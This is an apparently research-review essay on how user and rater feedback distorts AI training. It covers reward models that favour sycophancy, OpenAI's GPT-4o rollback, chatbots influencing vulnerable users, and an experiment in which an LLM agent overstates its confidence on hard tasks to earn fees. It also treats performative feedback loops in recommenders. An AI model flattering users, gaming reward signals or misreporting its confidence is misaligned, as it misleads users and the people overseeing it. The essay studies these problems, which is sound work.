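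Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, answers that agree always score 1 point more than corrections, and w is 1. Optimization raises the share of agreeing answers to about 40%. If corrections scored 1 point more instead, the share would fall to about 8%. If the starting model never agreed with the claim, the share would stay at zero, because optimization of this kind only reweights answers the model already gives.

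When optimization is weak (a large w), comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer is enough to predict which kind will become more common. Strong optimization (a small w) can reverse the result, because it favours the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose that corrections always score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 5% score 5. Agreeing answers then average −0.7, and with w at 10 their share falls from 20% to 19%. With w at 1, their share rises to about 66%, although a developer who checked only the average reward would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

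Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the raters. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them over corrections is positive. That average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the votes. Suppose they win 60% of the votes against nine corrections out of ten, but only 1% against the tenth, which is excellent. They win 54% of all votes, but their average log-odds is about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward.

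To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest.

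Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as users do when they press thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. If they are right, ordinary users' feedback would produce more sycophancy than independent annotators' feedback, even if the users were completely sincere.

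They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with false claims. In the example with a 1-point gap, the right penalty is 1 point, which keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that, of all models that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting model, the smallest sufficient penalty produces the one closest to the result of normal training. But the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a chatbot optimized against an unreliable one may learn to exploit its mistakes. They don't test the penalty in training.

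### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

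OpenAI believes the update's changes, including the new signal from users' ratings, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of users can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

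Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. The trial's measures included users' ratings, so the trial shared a bias with part of the training. Adding more users to a trial doesn't remove that bias if they all tend to reward the same flaw.

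The case fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case isn't a clean test. OpenAI also published nothing about which users the update affected most.

Another developer reached a similar view of thumbs-up data because the ratings can mislead a reward model even when no one manipulates the users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a commercial chatbot, reports that users often pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while exchanging thanks and saying good night. A reward model trained on these ratings learned to score pleasantries highly. Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, so the model favoured long answers over such questions. The developers stopped optimizing directly for thumbs-up ratings and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

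### Which real users are influenced most

Studies of real people suggest that a taste for sycophancy extends beyond a small minority. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Given a choice of response styles, most participants chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one at 4.47. If most people reward some flattery, a chatbot can benefit from flattering users without singling any of them out.

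*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on who is easiest to persuade. In its experiments, chatbots argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Three of the experiments, with 671 students in total, also measured personality. *Need for cognition*, a liking for effortful thinking, mattered most. Each additional standard deviation lowered the chatbot's success rate by about 4 percentage points. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate answers at first, but the chatbot changed their minds just as easily.

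Participants' confidence had a larger effect. Among participants who started with the right answer, the chatbot persuaded an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident to abandon it, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. The chatbot also tended to be more persuasive when it opened with flattery, although the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

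People who like effortful thinking may also be more likely to think about how a system will use their feedback. If so, these results would give the conjecture some support, but Jones and colleagues didn't measure strategic behaviour, and the 4-point difference is small. The researchers also instructed the chatbots to persuade, whereas training on feedback might produce other methods that work on other people.

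*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined whether sycophantic chatbots push people's choices further apart by encouraging whatever each person already leans towards. On average, choices became more alike, and this effect was if anything stronger among frequent AI users, so the chatbot may have influenced them more. Warning people about sycophancy may not protect them, since *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels left users just as susceptible.

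Targeting would bring a model more reward if messages tailored to a person were much more persuasive than general ones, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization had only small effects. But the chatbot in therapy-talk only had to learn which users would reward encouragement, and didn't depend on finely tailored arguments.

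In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to flag conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Flagged conversations were more common when users seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the chatbot or dependent on it, or when they treated it as an authority.

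This pattern resembles the gameable group in therapy-talk, whose members were gullible or overdependent. However, it doesn't show that Claude influenced vulnerable people more strongly. People in a crisis may bring more personal questions, and in many flagged conversations the user was asking for validation or instructions. The study also analyzed each conversation separately, so it couldn't track how a person changed over time.

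In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, probably because many had come to regret it. Real ratings therefore create some of the same incentive as the feedback from Williams and colleagues' simulated users, at least until people notice the harm.

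Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this incentive on to a chatbot. They used one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgment. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the share that took over the user's judgment changed little. This reward model was not trained on thumbs-up ratings alone, so the test doesn't show what a chatbot would learn from those.

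## Whether understanding the system protects a user

If a system influences non-strategic users most, understanding the system should partly protect people. No experiment on real users seems to test this directly, but researchers have used several models to compare users who differ in what they know about a system or in how far ahead they plan.

### An agent that earns a fee when people use it

*The Confidence Game* (October 2026) models a person deciding whether to hand a task to an AI agent. For example, a software engineer asks a coding agent how confident it is that it can build a feature, then either delegates the work or does it alone. The agent earns a fee whenever the engineer delegates, even if it fails.

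In the paper's experiments, a finished task is worth 1. Doing it alone always works but takes effort worth 0.5, which leaves 0.5. Delegating subtracts 0.1. The agent succeeds 85% of the time on an easy task, which leaves the user 0.75 on average, but only 15% of the time on a hard one, which leaves 0.05. The user should therefore delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones alone. Only the agent can distinguish them, and it reports either high or low confidence.

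The game has two rounds. Some agents are honest, and others report whatever earns them the most in fees. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and weak agents find only 20% easy. The user doesn't know which kind of agent they have, and must delegate a task to find out whether the agent would have succeeded at it.

The researchers prove that honest reporting by every agent isn't an equilibrium. If users believed that all reports of high confidence were honest, they would blame a failure on bad luck. An agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation.

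They then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks, but also on 56% of the hard ones. In a second test, the model answered real mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances of being right. When the researchers simply asked for its confidence, 87% of the answers it rated at 90% or more were right. Within the game, only 74% of the answers it rated that highly were right.

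### What the sophisticated user gets back

The researchers compare two users with a third whose agents all report honestly. The naive user believes every report, while the sophisticated user knows how often strategic agents bluff and decides accordingly. The researchers split the naive user's loss into *information destruction*, which the sophisticated user also suffers, and *exploitation*, which only the naive user suffers.

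A simplified example with a single round of 100 tasks shows how the two parts arise. Suppose the agent bluffs on half of its hard tasks, and the sophisticated user knows this and how able the agent is. Compared with working alone, the user gains 0.25 on each easy task they delegate and loses 0.45 on each hard one.

| | Able agent (80 easy tasks, 20 hard) | Weak agent (20 easy tasks, 80 hard) |
|---|---|---|
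| Gain if the agent were honest | 20 | 5 |
| Naive user's gain | 15.5 | −13 |
| Sophisticated user's gain | 15.5 | 0 |
| Information destruction | 4.5 | 5 |
| Exploitation | 0 | 13 |

The able agent succeeds on 77% of the tasks it reports as easy. Delegating is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 60%, so the sophisticated user delegates all of these tasks, as the naive user does. The sophisticated user knows that 10 of the 90 "easy" reports are bluffs, but not which 10. The weak agent succeeds on only 38% of the tasks it reports as easy, so the sophisticated user does everything alone. This avoids the loss of 13 but also gives up the gain of 5 that an honest agent would have brought.

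Across all the beliefs about agents that the researchers tried, the naive user loses 68% of the possible gains from delegation because of the language model's reporting. Information destruction makes up 71% of this loss. So out of every 100 points of possible gain, each kind of user loses about 48 to information destruction, and the naive user loses about 20 more.

Sophistication helps least with the agents that people have most reason to trust. Information destruction makes up 59% of the naive user's loss if one agent in ten is honest, but 95% if nine in ten are. Sophistication helps most with bad agents. A sophisticated user with correct beliefs about the agents can never lose more than the whole possible gain, because they can always work alone. A naive user loses 562% of the possible gain if every agent is strategic and weak, and 36% if every agent is strategic but able. A naive user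 who faces only strategic agents is better off without them unless at least 64% are able.

Knowing how agents report can leave a user worse off if the user is wrong about which agents they face. In one of the paper's examples, all the agents are strategic and able, but both users think half are honest and half are weak. The agents bluff on half of their hard tasks in the first round and on all of them in the second. In the first round, both users delegate after every high report and earn 0.655 on average. If the agent fails or reports low confidence in that round, the sophisticated user concludes it is probably weak and stops delegating. The sophisticated user earns 0.576 in the second round, while the naive user keeps trusting high reports and earns 0.61. When all agents are strategic and report as the language model actually did, the naive user does better than this kind of sophisticated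 user if more than 73% of agents are able.

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The user is a formula, and the prompt told the language model that it was strategic and should maximize its fees. The researchers also assumed, rather than measured, how the model would report in the second round. With other prompts, the naive user's loss rose to as much as 85%.

The split also treats the agent's reporting as fixed. In the paper's theory, an agent bluffs less often when users trust it less, provided it cares enough about future fees and would lose the user's trust after a failure. So if many users became more sceptical, agents might report more honestly, which would help naive users too.

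### Correcting for a known bias

Understanding the system protects a user better when the bias is constant and known. If an adviser always adds 10 points to an estimate, a user who knows this can subtract 10 and recover the original exactly.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* uses a model based on this idea to explain why sycophantic advice brought its 1,500 participants' choices closer together. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the option a person was leaning towards than against it, but people who expect this slant can discount it and still learn something. The advice made participants more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, participants' choices converged less. This would happen if people discounted only the bias they were used to. If the adviser in the example starts adding 20 points, someone who still subtracts 10 will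 end up 10 points too high.

The researchers suggest that people who rarely use AI, whose choices converged less, may be more naive about sycophancy, which would support the conjecture. If so, frequent users move further from their first inclination because they learn more from the advice, and a larger change of mind doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. However, the researchers didn't assign people to use AI often or rarely, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

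Knowing about a bias helps less when the user can't tell which messages it affects. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is unsure whether, say, vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. A sycophantic reply is the evidence, real or invented, that best supports that opinion.

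In these simulations, a user who trusts the chatbot changes their odds by a factor of 1.5 with each piece of evidence. They become 99% sure of something false once they have heard 12 more pieces of evidence for it than against it. This almost never happened within 100 rounds if the chatbot was impartial, but happened half the time if every reply was sycophantic. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and reasoned perfectly about how sycophantic it was, became deluded less often. But some still did, even when the chatbot could state only true facts. Chandra and colleagues also describe two real people who came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

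### Judging from a few photos

A system that chooses which true facts to show can badly harm naive users. *Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) models a booking site that describes each hotel with a few photos. All the photos are genuine, but the site picks whichever ones will get the user to book. The naive user judges each hotel as if the photos showed everything about it. This user is closer to being non-strategic than the naive user in *The Confidence Game*, because they just apply their real preferences to what is on the screen.

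Suppose a user wants a hotel with a sea view and no building site next door, and the booking site shows one photo per hotel. Of 100 hotels, 98 have both the view and the building site, one has only the view, and one has only the building site. The booking site shows the sea whenever the hotel has a view of it. The naive user accepts 99 hotels, only one of which is suitable, and correctly rejects the last, so they are right about 2 hotels out of 100. As the share of hotels with both features approaches 100%, the user's accuracy approaches zero.

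A simple rule avoids this. Nair and colleagues describe an "agnostic" user who ignores the photos and checks whether most hotels in a record of past stays were worthwhile. This user accepts every hotel if most were and rejects every hotel if most weren't. In the example, the agnostic user rejects everything and is right 99 times out of 100. With enough past stays, the rule's accuracy approaches the share of good hotels or the share of bad ones, whichever is larger, and the site can't lower it. But this is only a guaranteed minimum, and it is no better than tossing a coin if half the hotels are good.

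Strategic users can do better by learning which photos to insist on. Suppose a user wants both a balcony and a sea view, and the site has room for two photos. The user can reject every hotel that doesn't show both. The site chooses photos to get the booking, so it will show both whenever the hotel has them, and the user makes no mistakes. If the site has room for only one photo, the user can't avoid every mistake.

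This works only for evidence that a hotel *has* something. The user can't demand a photo proving that there is no building site nearby, and in the first example even a strategic user can do no better than reject everything. People with complicated tastes are also harder to protect. They need more photos per hotel and more past stays to learn from, because 400 possible features form 79,800 pairs. Nair and colleagues therefore expect users with unusual, eclectic tastes to remain easier to manipulate.

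Nair and colleagues prove that if the site is designed to serve the user's interests, judging by the photos alone is the best policy, so naivety does no harm. But the best design for a helpful system can still depend on whether its users are sophisticated or naive. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers an AI that can show a person only some of the facts about a case. For example, it might show the first of two test results only when the second is the same. A doctor who knows this rule can work out the second result, but one who doesn't learns only the first. The paper proves that the best way of choosing facts for sophisticated people can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and vice versa.

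### How far ahead a user has to plan

Some users understand a system perfectly and still get recommendations they don't want, because steering it takes patience. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models a platform that maximizes engagement and users who spend the most time on things they value less. In one example, a person opens a music service at work wanting calm music. They also love a singer whose songs distract them, and once one of those songs starts, they keep listening. The user's deliberate side decides whether to start listening, and their impulsive side decides when to stop.

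Suppose that each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to the user and each recommendation of the singer is worth 8. The service starts with the singer. Refusing costs the user 8 now, but the service then switches to calm music for the rest of the session. If the user values each step at γ times the one before, refusing is worthwhile when γ × 10 is more than 8, so γ has to be above 0.8. The paper expresses this as an effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the condition becomes

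horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)),

where r is the value of each kind of music. Here the user needs a horizon of more than 10/2 = 5 steps. Users with shorter horizons accept the singer every time and lose 2 points per step for as long as they listen. The closer the two options are in value, the further ahead the user has to look. If the singer were worth 5, a horizon of just over 2 steps would be enough, but if the singer were worth 9, it would have to be over 10.

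Other users affect this burden because they determine what the service recommends first. Suppose that the singer holds people's attention for 10 minutes, that calm music holds it for 6, and that the service looks only one recommendation ahead. If people who want calm music refuse the singer, and the singer's fans refuse calm music, the service will start with calm music when more than 62.5% of users want it. Users who want calm music then get it without having to refuse anything.

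Now suppose that 70 users out of 100 want calm music, but 40 of them are short-sighted and accept the singer anyway. They belong to several groups, none large enough to change the first recommendation by itself. Starting with the singer now brings 700 minutes of listening, from these 40 and the 30 fans, while starting with calm music would bring 420. The other 30 people who want calm music therefore have to refuse the singer first. The short-sighted users get a worse feed and make the far-sighted ones give up more to steer the system.

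Platforms can reduce the burden with a button that lets users signal a lack of interest at a small loss to themselves. Users can then listen to the singer sometimes and still make their preference clear. If a user loses 0.8 points by pressing the button, the necessary horizon in the example falls from 5 steps to 3. However, users' tastes stay fixed in this model, so it covers a system's control over what people see but not persuasion.

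### Outthinking other users

Understanding how other users will behave can also fail to help. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) studies this with *level-k* reasoning, an idea from behavioural economics in which each higher level looks one step further ahead. For example, suppose job applicants face an automatic CV filter. A level-0 applicant is non-strategic and leaves their CV as it is. A level-1 applicant adds keywords that the current filter rewards. A level-2 applicant expects everyone else to do this, works out which keywords the filter will reward after retraining, and uses those instead.

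Zhu and colleagues prove that, under the standard conditions for convergence, retraining reaches the same stable model for any mixture of applicants at level 1 and above. Deeper reasoning only speeds this up. If the distance to the stable model halves each round with level-1 applicants, it falls to a quarter each round with level-2 applicants. Once the model is stable, retraining doesn't change it, so a level-2 applicant predicts the same filter that a level-1 applicant sees. Both choose the same keywords and do equally well.

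The theorem compares strategic users only with one another, so it doesn't rule out a loss for level-0 users. At the stable model, a strategic applicant can leave their CV unchanged, so they change it only if they expect to benefit.

Users who coordinate can achieve what a clever user acting alone can't, because a group can change the model itself. Suppose users would honestly rate a kind of video 3 out of 5 on average, but one group wants the system to predict 4. One person's rating hardly affects the prediction, so a member who acts alone has no reason to lie. But if the group is half of all users and its members all give a 5, while everyone else's ratings still average 3, the system predicts 4.

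Larger groups don't always do better. If 80% of users gave the video a 5, the system would predict 4.6, which is more than the group wanted. Zhu and colleagues found a similar overshoot in simulations with credit data, where a strategy designed for one group size worked less well in a larger group. When the group's goal was the exact opposite of the developer's, members also did worse as the group grew, because the model adapted to them. Zhu and colleagues count only the benefit to members in these comparisons, but in the video example, other users who wanted an accurate prediction would get a worse one.

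### Where sophistication makes a difference

These results support a limited version of the first conjecture. Sophistication mostly protects people by giving them a reason to refuse something, such as a weak agent's offer or a hotel whose photos leave out what they need to see. Naive users therefore lose much more than sophisticated users when a system is bad enough that they should refuse it. When a system is worth using despite its distortions, knowing about them often doesn't change the decision, and both kinds of user lose about the same amount. Sophisticated users also can't recover information the system has hidden, and one person can rarely change a model that many people share.

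It is less certain that non-strategic users lack this protection. In *The Confidence Game* and the simulations of delusional spiraling, naive users are people who trust the system too much. Someone who never thinks about how a chatbot will use their ratings may still doubt what it tells them, and would then avoid much of the exploitation.

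## Why feedback from non-strategic users can mislead

Someone can distrust a recommender and still watch whatever it puts at the top of the page. The viewing is sincere, but it is partly a reaction to the system's prediction. Hardt's model shows how far retraining on such feedback can inflate predictions while they remain perfectly accurate.

### How an accurate prediction can be too high

The earlier example had a single video with a feedback coefficient of 0.5. Hardt also lets the stable signal s and the feedback coefficient β differ between items. If the deployed model predicts h(x) for item x, the average response is

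s(x) + β(x) × h(x).

Developers who retrain by minimizing squared error replace h(x) with this average, because no other prediction has a lower squared error. The stable point is therefore

h(x) = s(x) / (1 − β(x)).

Retraining converges to this point if β is between −1 and 1. With a β of 0.8, the stable prediction is five times the signal, and with 0.9 it is ten times. A negative β makes the stable prediction smaller than the signal. At −0.5, it is two thirds of the signal.

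Testing a stable model on new users doesn't expose this distortion if they see the same promoted items and react the same way. In Hardt's model, changing how often the system shows each item also makes no difference, as long as no item disappears altogether.

### A ranking that flips

Hardt's model doesn't distinguish types of user, so the next two examples apply it to them with assumed numbers.

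Suppose that video A mostly reaches strategic users who pay little attention to what the platform promotes, so its β is 0.1. Video B mostly reaches non-strategic users who tend to watch whatever is at the top, so its β is 0.8. Without promotion, people would watch A for 2 minutes and B for 1. The predictions start at zero and develop as follows:

| Retraining round | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
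|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.44 |
| Stable point | 2.22 | 5.00 |

B overtakes A in the third round and ends up far ahead, although people would watch it for only half as long without promotion. Nobody gave false feedback, and both final predictions are exactly right. The ranking was correct after the first round because no prediction had yet affected the responses.

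### One prediction for two kinds of user

A platform may also make one prediction for everybody. Suppose all users would watch a video for 1 minute without promotion, 70% are non-strategic with a β of 0.8, and 30% are strategic with a β of 0.1. The average β is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, so the prediction settles at 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.44 minutes.

At that point non-strategic users watch for 2.95 minutes on average and strategic users for 1.24. The prediction is right on average, but too low for non-strategic users and too high for strategic users. A developer who compares the groups would probably conclude that non-strategic users like the video more than twice as much, although both groups like it equally. Strategic users' feedback is closer to the signal here, but only because the example gives them a smaller β.

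No study has measured β separately for the two groups, and there is no general reason for it to be smaller for strategic users. Because they adapt to the model, they may react to its predictions more strongly than other users do. In the earlier example of answer length, strategic raters' feedback pointed to 40 words when the chatbot wrote 140 and to 190 when it wrote 40, which corresponds to a β of −1.5.

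That example also shows that the stable signal, s, isn't always what people want. The strategic raters want 100 words, but their ratings follow the formula 250 − 1.5 × the current length, so their stable signal is 250 words. Their preference matches their stable point instead, which is 250/2.5 = 100. Reading s as a preference makes sense only for people who would respond honestly if the model had no influence on them.

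### Evidence that ratings follow predictions

The best evidence for a positive β in sincere feedback comes from research on anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to move towards a number they have just seen. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them. Their ratings moved towards the rating a recommender had shown them, and the effect was roughly linear, as Hardt's formula assumes.

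The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the recommender was, so it wasn't just a reaction to seeing a number. People who trust a system less may therefore have a smaller β, which would protect sceptical users whether or not they are strategic. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues investigated whether the way a system displays its predicted ratings changes the bias. If it does, β depends on the page design as well as the user.

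*Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* points out that this bias arises in normal use, because every recommender makes some prediction errors and users' ratings then move towards the mistaken predictions. Those ratings usually become training data, and the paper simulates the long-run effect on the recommender.

Adomavicius and colleagues note that anchoring also gives manipulators an opportunity. Suppose fake accounts in Hardt's model add 0.2 to an item's average rating. The stable prediction rises by 0.2 if β is zero, but by 0.2/(1 − 0.8), or a full point, if β is 0.8. The manipulation is five times as effective in the second case because sincere users keep responding to the inflated prediction.

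Something similar can happen when people check a language model's work. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 labels for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. The model scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. A company that asks people to approve a model's labels could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in the model.

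### What regularization repairs

If β is 1 or more, ordinary retraining never settles. With a signal of 1 and a β of 1.5, the predictions starting from zero run 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on without limit. Developers can prevent this with regularization, which here means adding a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction to the error. The next prediction becomes

(s(x) + β(x) × h(x)) / (1 + δ),

and the stable point becomes s(x) / (1 + δ − β(x)). Retraining converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control any amount of feedback. With a β of 1.5 and a δ of 1, the prediction settles at twice the signal.

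If β is the same for every item, the penalty also preserves the ranking, because every stable prediction is the same multiple of its signal. This is the basis for Hardt's optimistic conclusion that repeated training will eventually settle on item quality, even if clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality.

If β varies, the ranking can still be wrong. In the two-video example, the stable predictions are 2/(0.9 + δ) for A and 1/(0.2 + δ) for B, so A ranks above B only if δ is more than 0.5. With δ = 1, the predictions are 1.05 and 0.83, so the order is right but A's lead is much too small. A larger δ brings the ratio closer to the true 2 to 1, but pushes both predictions towards zero.

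The penalty needed also depends on numbers the developer doesn't know. If A's signal were 1.1 instead of 2, δ would have to exceed 6.8 to put A first. Setting δ equal to β would make the stable prediction equal the signal, but the developer would have to know β, and a single δ can't match several values of β.

Hardt's alternative is normalization, which rescales the predictions after every round to keep their overall size the same. This can recover the right ranking however strong the positive feedback is. But the proof also requires that feedback not change the direction of the signal by favouring some items over others, and it does when β is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B.

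### Recovering the feedback coefficient

Developers can estimate β from how predictions change during retraining. Without a penalty, the predictions for video B are 1, 1.8 and 2.44. They rise by 0.8 and then by 0.64, which is 0.8 times as much, so β is 0.8. The signal is then 1.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. This calculation needs only two rounds of retraining, even if the predictions are still far from their stable point. With a penalty, developers have to multiply the ratio by 1 + δ to get β.

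The method assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. Suppose video B becomes more popular for some outside reason, and its signal rises from 1 to 1.2 before the second round. The predictions are then 0, 1 and 2. Both changes are 1, so the developer would estimate a β of 1 and wrongly conclude that the prediction will never settle. With real data, sampling error can also distort the ratio, especially once the changes become small.

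Pooled data shows only the average β. In the example with one shared prediction, the predictions run 1, 1.59 and 1.94, and each change is 0.59 times the one before. The predictions would be the same if every user had a β of 0.59, or if 59% had a β of 1 and the rest had a β of zero. If the strategic 30% had a β of −1.5, the average would be only 0.11, and the developer would see little sign of feedback even though 70% of users had a β of 0.8.

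Data from a single deployed model is usually even less informative. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that such data generally can't identify the effect of predictions if a fixed rule calculates them from the features of each case. People with the same features always get the same prediction, so nobody can see how they would have responded to a different one. For example, viewers watch for 5 minutes at video B's stable point. This fits a signal of 1 with a β of 0.8, a signal of 3 with a β of 0.4, or a signal of 5 with no feedback.

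Randomly varying the prediction solves the problem if the platform records which prediction each person received. Suppose it treats video B as a 4-minute video for some randomly chosen users and as a 6-minute video for others. Average viewing times of 4.2 and 5.8 minutes would imply a β of 1.6/2, or 0.8. If the platform also knew who was strategic, it could calculate β for each group. But some users would get worse recommendations during the test, and a lender couldn't reasonably set people's interest rates at random.

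Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also give two conditions under which random variation isn't necessary, provided the effects of the features and the predictions add together. One is that the system makes yes-or-no predictions. If a platform promotes only videos that score above some cut-off, a sudden jump in viewing at the cut-off must come from the promotion, since videos just above and below it are otherwise nearly the same. The other is that the predictions follow a more complicated pattern than people's tastes do. If tastes change in a straight line with a video's length but predictions follow a curve, any curve in the responses shows the effect of the predictions.

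One test used American census data with simulated reactions to income predictions. When none of the three conditions held, including the recorded predictions in the training data made a model worse at forecasting how people would respond to a new system. Any one of the conditions was enough to prevent this.

### When a trial group confirms the predictions

Companies often try a new model on some users before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a trial can reveal if both the sample and the wider population react to the model. In one example, a company tests a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the drivers in the trial make the app's forecasts come true, while drivers elsewhere make them wrong.

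In Hardt's model, suppose that everyone in a trial has a β of 0.8 and a signal of 1, so the prediction settles at 5 and is exactly right. If people outside the trial have the same signal but a β of −0.1, their average response to that prediction will be 0.5. We could therefore see perfect predictions in a trial of non-strategic users, however large, and still learn very little about how strategic users will respond.

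Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can perform outside its sample than within it. They assume only that the data doesn't change too abruptly when the model or the earlier data changes, not that people react in any particular way. The limits rise with the share of people in the sample whose data changes after the model makes its predictions. This creates a trade-off, because a model that changes more people's behaviour leaves its developers with less reliable data about everyone else.

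German employment records illustrate the trade-off. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and successful training makes those predictions less accurate. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their records within two weeks. With 95% confidence, the model's error in the whole population would exceed its error in the sample by at most 0.30. Of this, 0.01 comes from ordinary sampling and 0.29 from possible reactions to the predictions. This limit is loose even though only 3% of the sample changed, since predicting a 50% chance of staying unemployed for everyone has an error of 0.69 on the same measure. The calculation is only an illustration, because the records don't include predictions that job centres made.

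Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the initial model, which developers fitted before anyone reacted, and using later rounds to estimate how many people will react. If 100, 60 and then 20 out of 1,000 people react in three rounds, developers can use the average of 6%, plus a margin for sampling error, instead of the worst case of 10%. This approach gives the tightest guarantee, but not necessarily the lowest error. For video B, the initial model correctly estimates the signal as 1 minute, but once the platform deploys the model, people watch for 1.8 minutes.

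The proofs also require a bowl-shaped loss, so they don't cover large neural networks.

### Inconsistent answers are a separate problem

Sincere feedback can be unreliable even when the system doesn't influence it, because people sometimes have no settled opinion to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two public data sets of human ratings. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

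Such extreme cases are rare, but smaller inconsistencies are common. In one part of the study, annotators rated the harmfulness of pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent. About 71% of the paired ratings differed by at most 15 points, but 17% differed by more than 30. There were only three such pairs, and one researcher decided what counted as equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each annotator's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. According to a more detailed account of the simulations, which used panels of five annotators, 17 verdicts changed when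 only the more consistent half was used and 11 when only the less consistent half was used.

These results show that the choice of annotators matters, but they do not show that the filtered verdicts are better. A theme can contain both mild and dangerous requests. Someone who gives 10 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods will look much less consistent than someone who gives every request about self-harm a 90. The measure may therefore favour strict annotators over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

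Collecting more ratings reduces the error from random inconsistency but not the error from influence. Suppose ratings vary randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 100 ratings will typically be within about 2 points of 50, and more ratings will bring it closer. If seeing the model's prediction adds 13 points to everyone's rating, the average will be close to 63 however many people take part. The link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings suggests that inconsistency may not be random, in which case a large sample would not make it harmless.

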